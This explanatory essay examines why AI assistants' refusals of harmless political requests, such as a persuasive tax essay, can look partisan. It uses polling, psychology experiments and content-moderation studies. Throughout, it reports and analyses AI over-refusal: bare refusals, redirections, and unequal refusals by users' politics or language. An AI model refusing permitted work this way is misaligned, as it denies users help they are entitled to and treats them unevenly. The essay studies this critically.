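# When cautious refusals make an AI system look politically biased

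## Political refusals and perceived neutrality

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to decline some requests, chiefly dangerous ones, and this caution sometimes extends to harmless requests about politics. Even when such a refusal has nothing to do with favouring a party, the user may take it as a sign that the system, or the company behind it, has picked a side. Few researchers have shown partisans a political refusal and asked how they interpreted it, so much of the evidence comes from related subjects, such as content moderation (a platform's decisions to remove, label or limit what users post) and people's reactions to refusals on other topics.

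Estimates of how many people this could affect depend on the wording of the survey. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 8 percent of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. Of that group, 40 percent wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, according to the news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). The figure is much larger when the question covers politics in general. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 adults, 56 percent said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves about 44 percent who do. That includes people who check a rumour or read up on a current issue, even if it has no bearing on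 an election. Supporters of the two parties seem about equally interested. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May poll of registered voters in which 15 percent of people voting for Democrats and 17 percent of people voting for Republicans said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates.

### One request, five responses

Suppose that a user asks an assistant for a persuasive essay in favour of a cut in income tax. Another user makes the mirror-image request, for a persuasive essay against the cut. Students and columnists write both kinds of essay all the time, and neither endangers anybody. The assistant could respond to the first user in at least five ways:

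- A bare refusal. The assistant replies that it can't help with that, and stops.
- A refusal with a reason. It declines and adds that it does not write one-sided political material for anyone.
- A redirection. It suggests a search engine or an official budget forecast, and writes no essay.
- A balanced discussion. It sets out the main arguments for and against the cut and endorses neither.
- Full help. It writes the essay.

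A refusal is a response that declines to do the task or answer the question, whether it is a bare refusal, an explained refusal or a redirection. Redirections are easy to overlook because they are polite and often point somewhere useful. In 2024, Gemini responded to questions about the American presidential election by saying it was still learning how to answer and suggesting Google Search, according to AllSides' *Google restricts AI chatbot Gemini from answering queries on global elections* (2024).

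*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes refusal from avoidance. For a system *M* and an input *x*, a refusal is an empty output, *M(x) = ∅*. Avoidance is a related reply that misses the point, defined as an output whose distance in meaning from the reply the user wanted exceeds some threshold *k*. In the paper's example, an assistant is asked what share of a budget should go to schools and replies that schools serve students aged 5 to 18. A redirection falls somewhere between the two, though the result is much the same for a person who wanted an essay.

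Refusing the tax essay would also be an over-refusal, which is the refusal of a harmless request that the system could properly have met. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) includes a similar category, "political refusals", among five forms of political bias. It defines these as cases where the model declines to engage with a political query without a valid justification under the company's own rules. The definition does not mention political sides, so an unjustified refusal counts as bias under it even if everyone receives the same refusal.

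Declining to take a side means discussing a political question without endorsing a position. A survey of the arguments answers a user who asks whether a tax cut is a good idea, but it does not fulfil a request for an essay in favour of one.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a refusal, and the published rates vary accordingly. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) includes answers that don't take a position. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* describes a test in which GPT-4, by a similarly broad count, refused 52 of 62 political items (84 percent), although many of those replies acknowledged the competing viewpoints. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) counts only responses that decline to help with the prompt or to answer it, and reports rates of 3 and 5 percent for two Claude models. The 84 and 3 percent figures therefore measure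 different behaviours, and they also come from different models and prompts.

A refusal is one-sided when an assistant declines a request from one political side but fulfills the matching request from the other, for example by writing an essay for a tax cut but not one against it. An assistant is even-handed when it gives matching requests from opposing sides help of similar depth and quality. Researchers test for both using paired prompts, which differ only in the political side they serve. Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs, including requests for persuasive essays. Under its grading, a model scores badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other, even though it refused neither request. Two bare refusals treat both users equally but are not even-handed in this sense, because neither user received any help.

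Perceived slant is the political lean that people see in a response, as distinct from any lean an automated test detects. It depends on the reader as well as the text. A supporter of a tax cut whose request gets a bare refusal may see a lean to the left, while an opponent who makes the opposite request and gets the same refusal may see a lean to the right.

### Where refusals come from

Most assistants are built on a large language model, which developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. Much of the model's caution comes from later training. As Timoneda explains, developers show the model examples of instructions paired with good responses, then have it generate several answers to each of many other prompts. Human annotators rank those answers. The developers use the rankings to build a second model, the reward model, which scores new answers,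 and they adjust the language model until its output scores highly. If annotators tend to rank a careful non-answer above a partisan essay, the adjusted model will produce more careful non-answers, including on prompts that no annotator saw.

The annotators also work from developers' rules about when to answer and when to stay neutral. These rules describe intended behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can lag behind the company's rules and inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with them. An assistant may therefore refuse requests that nobody decided it should refuse.

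Developers' aims can also conflict. Anthropic has rewarded Claude in training for matching certain character traits, and one of its published examples is to avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". The company also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. Both aims apply to the tax essay, so a model trained toward both might write it on one occasion and decline on another.

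Other refusals come from outside the model. A system prompt, the set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts, may include rules for handling political questions. A classifier can block a request before it reaches the model, and a filter can alter an answer before the user sees it. Fisher and colleagues note that such detectors use either fixed lists or trained classifiers, and that their designers struggle to decide how political a text must be to warrant a refusal. A fixed list that includes the word "election" would catch both a question about polling hours and a request for propaganda.

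Developers disclose only some of a system's components, so outsiders usually cannot tell which one produced a given refusal. In October 2026, AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google's search engine, named Donald Trump as the winner of the 2016 presidential election but sent people who asked about 2020 to the Federal Election Commission. Some users saw a partisan motive. Google blamed a "technology gap", as Bickerton reported in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (2026). In *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, Molloy (2026) gathered reports that Google's separate Gemini app named Joe Biden as the winner, and that AI Mode did too for people who connected from other countries. This suggests that the refusal came from a layer around the model rather than from a gap in what the model had learned, but nobody outside Google could confirm it.

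### Why developers are cautious about politics

One worry is that anyone can quote an assistant's essay as the company's view, because it reaches readers under the company's brand. This risk has shaped products before. CryptoSlate's *Google blocks Gemini from responding to political queries globally following India controversy* describes how Google extended its limits on election questions to the whole world in 2024, a year of many elections. Stray, Yang and colleagues note in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) that the White House mandated "ideologically neutral" AI for government contractors in July 2025. A company whose assistant appears partisan may now lose business as well as goodwill.

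The other worry is error, since someone who receives the wrong registration deadline may lose the chance to vote. Recent measurements of accuracy vary widely. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics, and nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, published in August 2026, reports lower error rates for routine questions about registration, dates and voting by mail. Google AI and ChatGPT had error rates of 6.9 and 8.2 percent in late 2025, and both fell to zero in a second round in early 2026, though the answers were still often incomplete. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, likewise described a study that found nearly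 a third of voting answers were incomplete or out of date.

The case for refusing to answer plain questions of procedure is weaker than it was in 2024, and developers have moved accordingly. Nix reported that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude had opened up to questions about the midterm elections, and Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) sets accurate and impartial answers as the goal. The tax essay carries little risk of giving a wrong deadline. It does carry a risk of attribution, and a rule that a developer wrote to keep voting information accurate could easily apply to the essay by accident.

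### Unequal treatment, perceived bias and lost trust

Arguments about political refusals often conflate three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a system refuses one side more than the other, which researchers can determine by testing it with enough paired prompts, without consulting users. The second is whether users see bias, which requires asking them. The third is whether users trust the system less, which needs separate evidence because a person may notice a lean, discount it, and keep using the assistant for everything else.

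The answer to one of these questions does not reliably predict the answers to the others. Stray and colleagues point out that a response, such as a refusal, can have no slant and still fail to win people's approval. Stanford Graduate School of Business, summarising another experiment, reports that users overwhelmingly see left-leaning slants in some of the most popular models, and that more users trust the answers when researchers prompt the models to be neutral. That experiment links trust to slant perceived in the content of answers, so it leaves open whether a refusal would have the same effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) measures persuasion, which is different from trust. A user who resists a chatbot's arguments because it seems partisan might still rely on it to explain a tax form.

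An AI system that refuses political questions about all parties equally can still look biased. In 2024, when Fox News Digital asked Gemini about the attempt to assassinate Trump, Gemini gave its stock reply for questions about elections and political figures. Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* attributed the refusal to Google's existing policy on election-related issues. A reader who saw only the exchange had no similar question about a Democrat to compare it with, and could not have known how broadly the policy applied.

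Unequal refusal can go unnoticed because users normally see only their own conversations. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems and randomly varied the user's politics. On abortion, Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and with almost nobody else. This is the broad count, which treats a balanced reply that takes no position as a refusal. In ordinary use, a liberal who received a neutral reply would have no reason to suspect that conservatives sometimes received a direct one, and a conservative who received a direct reply would have no reason to feel singled out.

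## Why a withheld answer can look partisan

Someone who asks for the tax essay and gets a refusal cannot tell from that conversation whether the assistant would have written the opposite essay. Newspapers and television have less of this problem, because people on both sides can look at the same article or broadcast and argue about it.

The user could open a new conversation and ask for the opposite essay, but a single attempt would prove little, because the assistant might respond differently the next time or might be responding to a detail the user never thought to change. Timoneda cites research by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 percent in English. A person who always wrote in Russian could have asked dozens of questions about Putin without learning that the language mattered.

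Several psychological theories describe how people judge a news source or an authority on incomplete evidence. Most predate AI assistants, so applying them to refusals takes some guesswork. They also make different predictions about Democrats and Republicans.

### The hostile media effect

Opposing partisans often see the same news coverage as biased against their own side. This tendency is called the hostile media effect, and its best-known demonstration is an experiment that Vallone, Ross and Lepper described in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985). They showed 144 Stanford students the same six clips, 36 minutes in total, of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. Sixty-eight students described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as mixed or neutral. After watching, the students rated the treatment of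 Israel on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair.

The pro-Israeli students gave an average rating of 2.9, the pro-Arab students 6.7 and the neutral students 3.8. The coverage may have leaned somewhat against Israel, given the neutral students' rating, but it cannot have leaned both for and against Israel.

The students disagreed partly about what the clips contained. Pro-Arab students reported that 42 percent of the references to Israel were favourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figure at 16 percent. The groups also applied different standards, since they still disagreed about bias after the researchers controlled for how favourable each student thought the content was. A viewer who thinks the facts overwhelmingly support one side will regard an even split as a distortion.

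A bare refusal has almost no content to misremember, so the difference in standards probably matters more here. A supporter of the tax cut who thinks the case for it is obvious may see no honest reason to withhold that case, and an opponent may think the same of the case against. The theory therefore predicts that Democrats and Republicans will each see a refusal of their own request as hostile to their side.

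The hostile media effect doesn't predict that everyone will see a withheld answer as biased. In pilot studies run after the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues found no general tendency to see hostile bias in the election coverage, but few participants felt strongly about either candidate. In the later Beirut study, students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side. An activist who wants the tax essay for a campaign should therefore react more strongly than a student writing about tax for a class.

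### Guessing at a motive

When an assistant gives no reason for a refusal, the user has to guess at one. *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) examines what people infer about others who decline to take sides. In one of its eleven experiments, participants read about a judge, a businessman or an elected representative who told a public audience that he or she could not take a side on a contentious issue. Participants then rated the speaker's private view from -3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative). The average rating was +1.11 when the audience was mostly liberal and -0.89 when it was mostly conservative. Participants seem to have reasoned that a speaker who agreed with the audience would have gained by saying so, and that silence therefore meant disagreement.

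Participants also trusted speakers who declined to take a side less than speakers who openly disagreed with them. In another experiment, a businessman who would not take a side on whether football players may kneel during the national anthem scored 3.48 on a seven-point trust scale, compared with 5.39 when he openly contradicted his audience. Giving a reason narrowed the gap but did not close it. Participants who imagined a new friend declining to take a side on gun control gave an average trust rating of 4.46 if the friend offered no reason, 4.80 if the friend preferred not to discuss politics with friends, and 4.97 if the friend saw good arguments on both sides. A friend who openly disagreed with them got 5.29. Of the reasons for not taking a side, claiming not to know enough about the issue earned the highest trust rating, 5.04, but it made the friend seem much less competent.

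These participants were judging people, who have opinions of their own to hide. Users of an assistant would have to attribute the hidden opinion to the company or to the system itself, and some may never do so. The study is also a closer match for a user who asks whether a tax cut is a good idea than for one who wants an essay written. But a company that sells to both parties has an obvious incentive to keep quiet, and Silver and Shaw found that incentives affected trust. Participants trusted a judge who called himself neutral on gun control less when he was running for re-election (3.19) than when he was about to retire (3.86).

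If users reason about assistants in this way, a refusal should look conservative to a liberal and liberal to a conservative. But what they already believe about the company could make one of these inferences easier than the other. Silver and Shaw showed participants a clip of a football team's owner avoiding a question about kneeling. Participants who thought his audience was liberal placed him slightly on the conservative side, but those who thought it was conservative placed him almost exactly in the middle. Silver and Shaw suggest that people already assumed a wealthy team owner would be conservative. By the same logic, users who assume technology companies lean left would be quicker to see a liberal motive when an assistant refuses a conservative request than a conservative motive when it refuses a liberal one.

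### Fair procedures

Procedural fairness is the fairness people see in how an authority reaches a decision, apart from whether they like the outcome. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, list four criteria that people use:

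- Voice, the chance to explain oneself.
- Neutrality, meaning that the authority applies its rules consistently and explains them.
- Respect, or courteous treatment.
- Trust that the authority means well.

A bare refusal of the tax essay does badly on most of these criteria. The assistant declines without letting the user explain what the essay is for and without explaining the rule. Consistency is the hardest criterion to satisfy because the user can't see how the assistant handles requests for the opposing essay. The assistant can explain that the rule covers both sides, but the user has to take the company's word for it.

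According to fairness heuristic theory, people who lack one kind of information about fairness tend to rely on whatever other kind they have. *How do I judge my outcome* (Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues, 1997) studied people who do not know what others received, and nearly every user of an AI assistant is in that position. The theory implies that these users will rely heavily on what they can see, such as the tone of the refusal and the reason it gives. When Katsaros and colleagues surveyed people who had recently broken Twitter's rules, respectful treatment had the strongest link with seeing the process as fair, ahead of the belief that Twitter treated everyone the same. The survey shows only a correlation, and platform experiments give less support to the importance of procedure. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) found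 that agreement with a decision mattered more than the process behind it.

Under this theory, Democrats and Republicans need not react differently to the same refusal, but they could if one party distrusts the developer more. Katsaros and colleagues note that people pay more attention to outcomes when they deal with outsiders, so a user who sees the company as part of the other political camp may care little about how politely it declined. In three studies, Bianchi, Brockner and Van den Bos found that people who distrusted an authority reacted especially well only when the outcome and the procedure were both good. A refusal with a courteous explanation offers a good procedure without a good outcome, so the explanation may help least with the users who most suspect bias.

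Suspicion of bias may also have little effect until something goes wrong. In an experiment in *How do people react to negative procedures?* (2005), an experimenter's stated bias in favour of another participant made people respond more negatively only if the procedure also denied them a chance to give their opinion. Similarly, a user could think for months that an assistant's maker leans left, and hold it against the assistant only after a refusal.

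### How far one refusal should move a belief

A calculation shows how prior suspicion and the visibility problem work together. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real assistant. Suppose an even-handed system refuses 20 percent of requests like the tax essay, whichever side they serve. A biased system refuses 60 percent of requests that serve the user's side and 5 percent of those that serve the other side. The user doesn't know which system they are using.

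A refusal of the user's own request is three times as likely if the system is biased (60 ÷ 20 = 3). Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the user should multiply the odds of bias by that ratio:

*odds of bias after the refusal = odds of bias before × 3*

A user who began at 50 percent had odds of 1 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75 percent. A user who began at 10 percent had odds of 1 to 9, which become 3 to 9, or 25 percent.

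Now suppose both users learn that the assistant also refused the mirror request. A biased system would do this 5 percent of the time and an even one 20 percent, so the odds that the system is biased fall to a quarter of what they were. The table shows the results, assuming that the two refusals are independent for a given type of system. It also covers two other things that might happen after the first refusal. The last row assumes that 95 percent of companies with even systems would publicly claim to be neutral, as would 90 percent of companies with biased systems.

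| What the user knows | Belief in bias, starting from 50% | Belief in bias, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refused the user's request | 75% | 25% |
| It also refused the mirror request | 43% | 8% |
| It met the mirror request instead | 78% | 28% |
| The company says it is neutral (mirror request unknown) | 74% | 24% |

After the same refusal, one user thinks bias is likely and the other still thinks it is unlikely, though both have reasoned correctly. Prior distrust therefore matters a lot, and it may differ by party. Among people who received no message about bias in an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party, though most people in this group had no strong views. A short message warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party made both Democrats and Republicans more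 suspicious, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. So the starting points in the table could change quickly if politicians attack a product.

Seeing both cases lowers the suspicious user's estimate of the chance that the system is biased from 75 to 43 percent. The company's assurance lowers it only to 74 percent, because a company with a biased system would probably give one too.

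In the row where the assistant fulfills the mirror request, the finished essay adds only three percentage points to either user's suspicion. This is perhaps more surprising, because a pair of screenshots showing one refused essay and one finished essay looks damning. But an even-handed system that refuses a fifth of such requests would write the mirror essay four times out of five. Telling an even-handed system from a partisan one requires repeating both requests many times.

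Real users are unlikely to follow the formula closely. *Procedural and Distributive Justice* reports that the information people receive first affects their judgement of fairness more than what they receive later. So evidence about the mirror request may help less if it arrives after the user has taken offence. A strong partisan might also explain it away, for instance by deciding that the other side's essay deserved a refusal and their own did not.

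### Could a refusal look neutral?

The calculation assumed that an even-handed system would usually write the essay. Some users may instead expect a neutral assistant to stay out of political persuasion altogether. If this restraint hypothesis is right, refusing every such request makes the assistant seem more neutral, because it signals that the company won't use its product to help either side.

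The same arithmetic can express this view if the user believes that an even system refuses every request for a persuasive political essay and the biased system behaves as before. A refusal is then more likely from the even system (100 percent against 60), so belief in bias falls from 50 to about 38 percent, or from 10 to about 6. The two accounts therefore disagree largely about what users think a neutral assistant would do. A refusal should raise suspicion only among people who think a biased system would refuse them more often than an even one.

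Research on people gives some support to the restraint hypothesis. Silver and Shaw described a businesswoman running for office who said she could not take a side on spending on border security. Her trust rating was 3.04. It rose to 5.02 when participants learned that she had privately told her husband she had always been neutral, which was close to the 5.21 she received when she openly opposed her audience. People apparently have little objection to neutrality they believe is sincere. Stray and colleagues found that AI answers giving both sides' arguments won similar approval from the two sides, with an average gap of less than 5 percent. Those answers took no side but still informed the reader, so the finding may have little bearing on refusals.

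A withheld answer can look partisan when users don't believe the company is neutral. Across 11 North American studies that Kelly (2026) describes in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*, people who claimed neutrality on controversial issues often met with scepticism. Gabrielle Adams, one of the researchers, said that others judged them to be about as immoral as someone with the opposing view. Users can't overhear a company's private conversations to check whether its neutrality is sincere, so the nearest equivalent is probably a published rule together with a visible refusal of the other side's request.

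An experiment could distinguish between these accounts. Researchers would recruit Democrats and Republicans, ask what each participant already believes about the assistant's politics and what a neutral assistant should do, and have them request an essay for their own side. They would randomly give each participant a refusal without an explanation, a refusal with one, or the essay. Some participants would also see how the assistant responded to the same request for the other side. The researchers would then ask which side the assistant favours, separately from whether the participant liked the response. Measuring these separately would take care, because Stray and colleagues found that ratings of approval, bias and fairness are strongly correlated. The idea that refusing some questions makes an assistant's other answers seem more accurate would need its own test, since an assistant can seem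 both accurate and partisan.

If the restraint hypothesis is right, participants from both parties should rate the assistant as more neutral after a refusal than after receiving the essay, especially if they expected a neutral assistant to refuse. If the hostile media effect is at work, committed partisans on both sides should see a refusal as favouring their opponents, and many should still see it that way after learning of the mirror refusal. If users reason roughly as in the calculation, learning of the mirror refusal should remove most of the suspicion, and any gap between the parties should shrink once the researchers account for participants' prior beliefs. If the explanation helps a lot even when participants can't see the mirror request, that would support procedural fairness. An explanation could also help somewhat under motive attribution, so the researchers would need to vary the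 company's apparent incentives as well, for example by telling some participants that a non-profit with no customers to lose runs the assistant.

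## What platform users believe about political moderation, and what the records show

How partisan a refusal looks depends heavily on what the user already believes about the company behind it. Pollsters have asked Americans for years whether social media companies treat political views unfairly, and some of those companies, including Google and Meta, now also make AI assistants. Researchers have also studied which posts and accounts the platforms took down, so we can compare the beliefs with the records.

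### Beliefs about censorship

Since 2018, the Pew Research Center (2024) has asked national samples how likely it is that social media sites "intentionally censor political viewpoints that they find objectionable". The table shows the percentage who answered "very likely" or "somewhat likely", with figures from *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (Anderson, 2024). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

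| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 72 | 85 | 62 |
| 2020 | 73 | 90 | 59 |
| 2022 | 77 | 92 | 66 |
| 2024 | 83 | 93 | 74 |

The parties differ more in how sure they are. In 2024, 66 percent of Republicans thought political censorship was very likely, compared with 25 percent of Democrats.

The question's wording does not specify which side is censored. A Democrat who knows that a platform bans white supremacist posts and approves of the ban could truthfully answer "very likely". So the 74 percent of Democrats who believe that platforms censor may not feel that they are being censored themselves.

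Pew also asked whose views major technology companies tend to support, which measures perceived slant more directly. In 2024, 71 percent of Republicans said the companies favoured liberals over conservatives, and 6 percent said the reverse. Half of Democrats said the companies supported both sides equally, 25 percent said they favoured conservatives, and 22 percent said they favoured liberals.

The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, surveyed 2,000 adults in August 2021. Forty-four percent said that social media companies' rules on what people can say were biased against Republicans, and 17 percent said they were biased against Democrats. Among Republicans, 79 percent saw bias against their own party, compared with probably 24 percent among Democrats. (Cato's summary words the Democratic figure the other way round, but only this reading fits the overall total.) The published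 results include no "don't know" responses, so some people with no real opinion may have guessed.

The hostile media effect appears here mainly on one side, because most Republicans saw the rules as hostile but most Democrats saw no bias against either party. Yet according to the Cato Institute, 66 percent of Democrats believed that employees let their political opinions influence how they write and enforce the rules, compared with 86 percent of Republicans. Many people, then, suspect a company's staff of political motives without concluding that the company works against them. Whether they draw that conclusion may depend on whether they think the staff share their politics.

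Distrust was also common at both ends of the political spectrum, for opposite reasons. Seventy-two percent of strong liberals and 88 percent of strong conservatives did not trust the companies to make fair decisions about what people may post. Sixty-eight percent of strong liberals thought Facebook did too little to monitor content, while 80 percent of strong conservatives thought it went too far. A company could not work out from a low trust score alone whether to remove more content or less.

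### After X and Meta loosened their rules

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X and relaxed some of its content rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, loosened its rules in January 2025. If strict moderation were the main cause of Republican suspicion, these changes should have reduced that suspicion.

Pew's censorship question gives only an early and partial test. Pew does not appear to have repeated it since February 2024, when Musk had run X for more than a year. The share of Republicans who believed platforms engaged in censorship had barely changed, from 92 percent in 2022 to 93 percent in 2024, while the share of Democrats had risen by eight points. But the question covers every platform, so a Republican could have approved of X and still suspected Facebook.

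*Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power in Politics* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that 69 percent of the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed in June 2026 said social media companies have too much power and influence in politics. The news report *Most Americans say social media companies have too much political power* (2026) puts the share at 71 percent of Republicans and 69 percent of Democrats. The figures were 82 and 63 percent in 2020, and 84 and 74 percent in 2024. The gap between the parties shrank from 19 points to 2 in six years, first because more Democrats held this view and then because fewer Republicans did.

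Looser rules may explain part of the Republican decline, but the presidency also changed hands in January 2025, and people tend to worry less about power when their own side seems to hold it. Polling on a related question shows this pattern. The share of Democrats who wanted the federal government to act against false information online fell from 70 percent in 2023, under Joe Biden, to 58 percent in 2025, under Donald Trump, according to AEI's *Declining support for policing online falsities buttresses an executive order*. Among Republicans, it rose from 28 to 43 percent.

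Republican and Democratic users' opinions of X have diverged. Pew Research Center's *Republicans and Democrats on X differ over the site's politics*, based on a survey in February and March 2025, reports that Republican users are far more positive about the platform than Democratic users. Some of that difference may come from who stayed on X. Baltimore Fishbowl's *Some social media platforms become more polarized, reflecting a hyper-partisan America* reports that the site's user base shifted from Democrats towards Republicans between 2023 and 2025.

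St. Aubin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Americans think about censorship of news in the U.S.* that substantial shares of adults still think social media companies intentionally keep news from the public. But how that distrust divides by party can change within a couple of years, so a developer that prepared only for conservative complaints about its assistant would be relying on polls from 2021 and 2024 that may be out of date.

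### People whose posts drew a penalty

Among social media users in the Cato survey, 35 percent of strong conservatives said that a post of theirs had been reported, flagged or removed, compared with 20 percent of strong liberals. When Cato included people who knew somebody this had happened to, the figures rose to 58 percent and 44 percent. The gap was smaller for suspensions, with 19 percent of strong conservatives and 12 percent of strong liberals saying they had had an account suspended. Nobody checked these answers against the platforms' records, and the question about posts counted a complaint by another user the same as a removal by the company.

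Some members of racial minorities, like some conservatives, see their group as a target. When asked, 43 percent of Asian Americans, 38 percent of Black Americans and 31 percent of Hispanic Americans said the rules were biased against racial minorities, as did 24 percent of white Americans. These beliefs don't closely match personal experience. Only 14 percent of Asian Americans reported having a post penalised, compared with 20 percent of both Black and white Americans. Many people who see bias must therefore have got that belief from something other than their own removals, perhaps from friends or the news. Similarly, a person may come to believe that an AI assistant is biased without ever having received a refusal.

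People were also unsure who made the decisions. When Cato asked whether employees or computer programs make most decisions to delete or flag posts, 22 percent said employees, 25 percent said computers and 53 percent said both equally. People are probably more likely to suspect a political motive if they think an employee made the decision than if they think a program did.

Penalties may reduce trust in a platform even among users who only see them applied to others. The First and Fourteenth Institute, which campaigns for free speech, polled 1,100 people with social media accounts. Fox Business' *Social media users spend less time and lose trust in platforms* reports that 49 percent had seen blocked or labelled content, and that 53 percent said such censorship made them trust the app less. The evidence is weak because the pollster has a cause to promote and people are poor judges of what changed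 their minds. The poll also doesn't distinguish a loss of trust from a belief that the platform is partisan.

Eighty percent of Cato's respondents thought a user who loses an account should be able to appeal. Eighty-eight percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats wanted appeals against a fact-checker's label to be decided by a different fact-checker. But the parties disagreed about whether Facebook should check facts at all, with 90 percent of Democrats in favour and 62 percent of Republicans against. Some support for fair procedure therefore seems not to depend on liking the policy, as theories of procedural fairness would predict. However, agreeing with a principle in a survey is easier than accepting a decision against oneself.

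### Equal rules, unequal results

Even if strong conservatives do have more posts removed than strong liberals, that alone would not show that a platform treats them unfairly, because the two groups may break the rules at different rates.

A hypothetical platform has 1,000 posts from each of two political sides. Ten percent of side A's posts and 4 percent of side B's break a rule. The moderators don't know which side a post comes from. They remove 90 percent of the violations and, by mistake, 1 percent of the harmless posts.

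| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 100 | 40 |
| Violations removed (90%) | 90 | 36 |
| Harmless posts | 900 | 960 |
| Harmless posts removed (1%) | 9 | 9.6 |
| Total removed | 99 | about 46 |

Side A loses more than twice as many posts, even though the moderators treated every violation alike and every harmless post alike. Its members would see their friends' posts disappear much more often than the other side's, and could easily conclude that the moderators were against them. But the moderators wrongly remove slightly more posts from Side B, because it has more harmless posts.

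Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation*, distinguish two formal standards that come apart in a case like this. One, called independence, requires the same removal rate for both sides:

*P(removed | side A) = P(removed | side B)*

The platform fails it, with rates of 9.9 and 4.6 percent. The other, called separation, compares only posts that are alike in the respect that is supposed to matter, here whether they break the rule:

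*P(removed | side A, breaks rule) = P(removed | side B, breaks rule)*

The platform meets this standard, since both rates are 90 percent, and it also removes harmless posts from each side at the same 1 percent rate. To meet both standards, it would have to change how it treats some users. If moderators removed 99 posts from side B while catching the same 36 violations, they would take down 63 harmless posts, or about 6.6 percent of that side's harmless posts instead of 1 percent.

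People who complain about bias usually have something like independence in mind, because they can see the totals. Companies usually appeal to separation in their defense. To settle the matter, researchers have to measure rule-breaking as well as removals, which is much harder.

### Comments on YouTube

In *Bias Misperceived* (2019), Jiang, Robertson and Wilson tried to do this for 84,068 comments on 258 YouTube videos that the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact had examined. They estimated each video's political leaning from how often registered Democrats and Republicans shared the website matched to its channel on Twitter. They collected the comments in January 2018 and counted any that had disappeared by June as moderated.

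In the raw data, 4.20 percent of comments on right-leaning videos disappeared, compared with 2.35 percent on left-leaning videos. A critic who saw only these numbers could reasonably suspect bias.

The researchers then controlled for other differences between the comments and videos, including swearing and hate speech, the number of views, likes and dislikes, and whether fact-checkers had judged the video false. They used these characteristics to estimate how likely each comment was to belong to a right-leaning video, known as its propensity score, and compared left and right comments with similar scores. With these controls, the difference between left and right was no longer statistically significant.

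Other differences remained. Comments on videos from ideologically extreme channels were about 50 percent more likely to disappear than those on videos from centrist channels. Comments on true videos were about 60 percent less likely to disappear than those on false ones. Comments posted after a fact-check were about 20 percent more likely to disappear than those posted before it.

This is good evidence that something other than a direct preference for the left explains most of the raw gap, but it has limits. Jiang and colleagues could not see who had removed a comment. Video uploaders and commenters can also delete comments, so some of the comments counted as "moderated" were not removed by YouTube's staff or software. The data also omit comments that disappeared before the first collection. Finally, the political labels were assigned to videos rather than commenters, and many people comment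 on videos they hate, so a liberal's insults under a conservative video would count on the conservative side.

Controlling for hate speech is fair if one accepts that platforms should remove it and that the word list identifies it correctly. Someone who thinks the hate speech rule itself targets conservative opinion would say that this control hides the bias the researchers were looking for.

### Suspensions on Twitter

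The raw gap was much larger in a study of account suspensions. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (*Nature*, 2024), Mosleh, Yang and colleagues followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 presidential election. Trump supporters were 4.4 times more likely to be suspended than Biden supporters, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*.

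The Trump supporters also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. A neutral policy of suspending people who spread misinformation would therefore have suspended them at a higher rate. The researchers found similar differences in sharing in data from 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Social media users' actions rather than biased policies could drive differences* concludes that a higher rate of suspension among conservatives is not in itself evidence of a biased policy.

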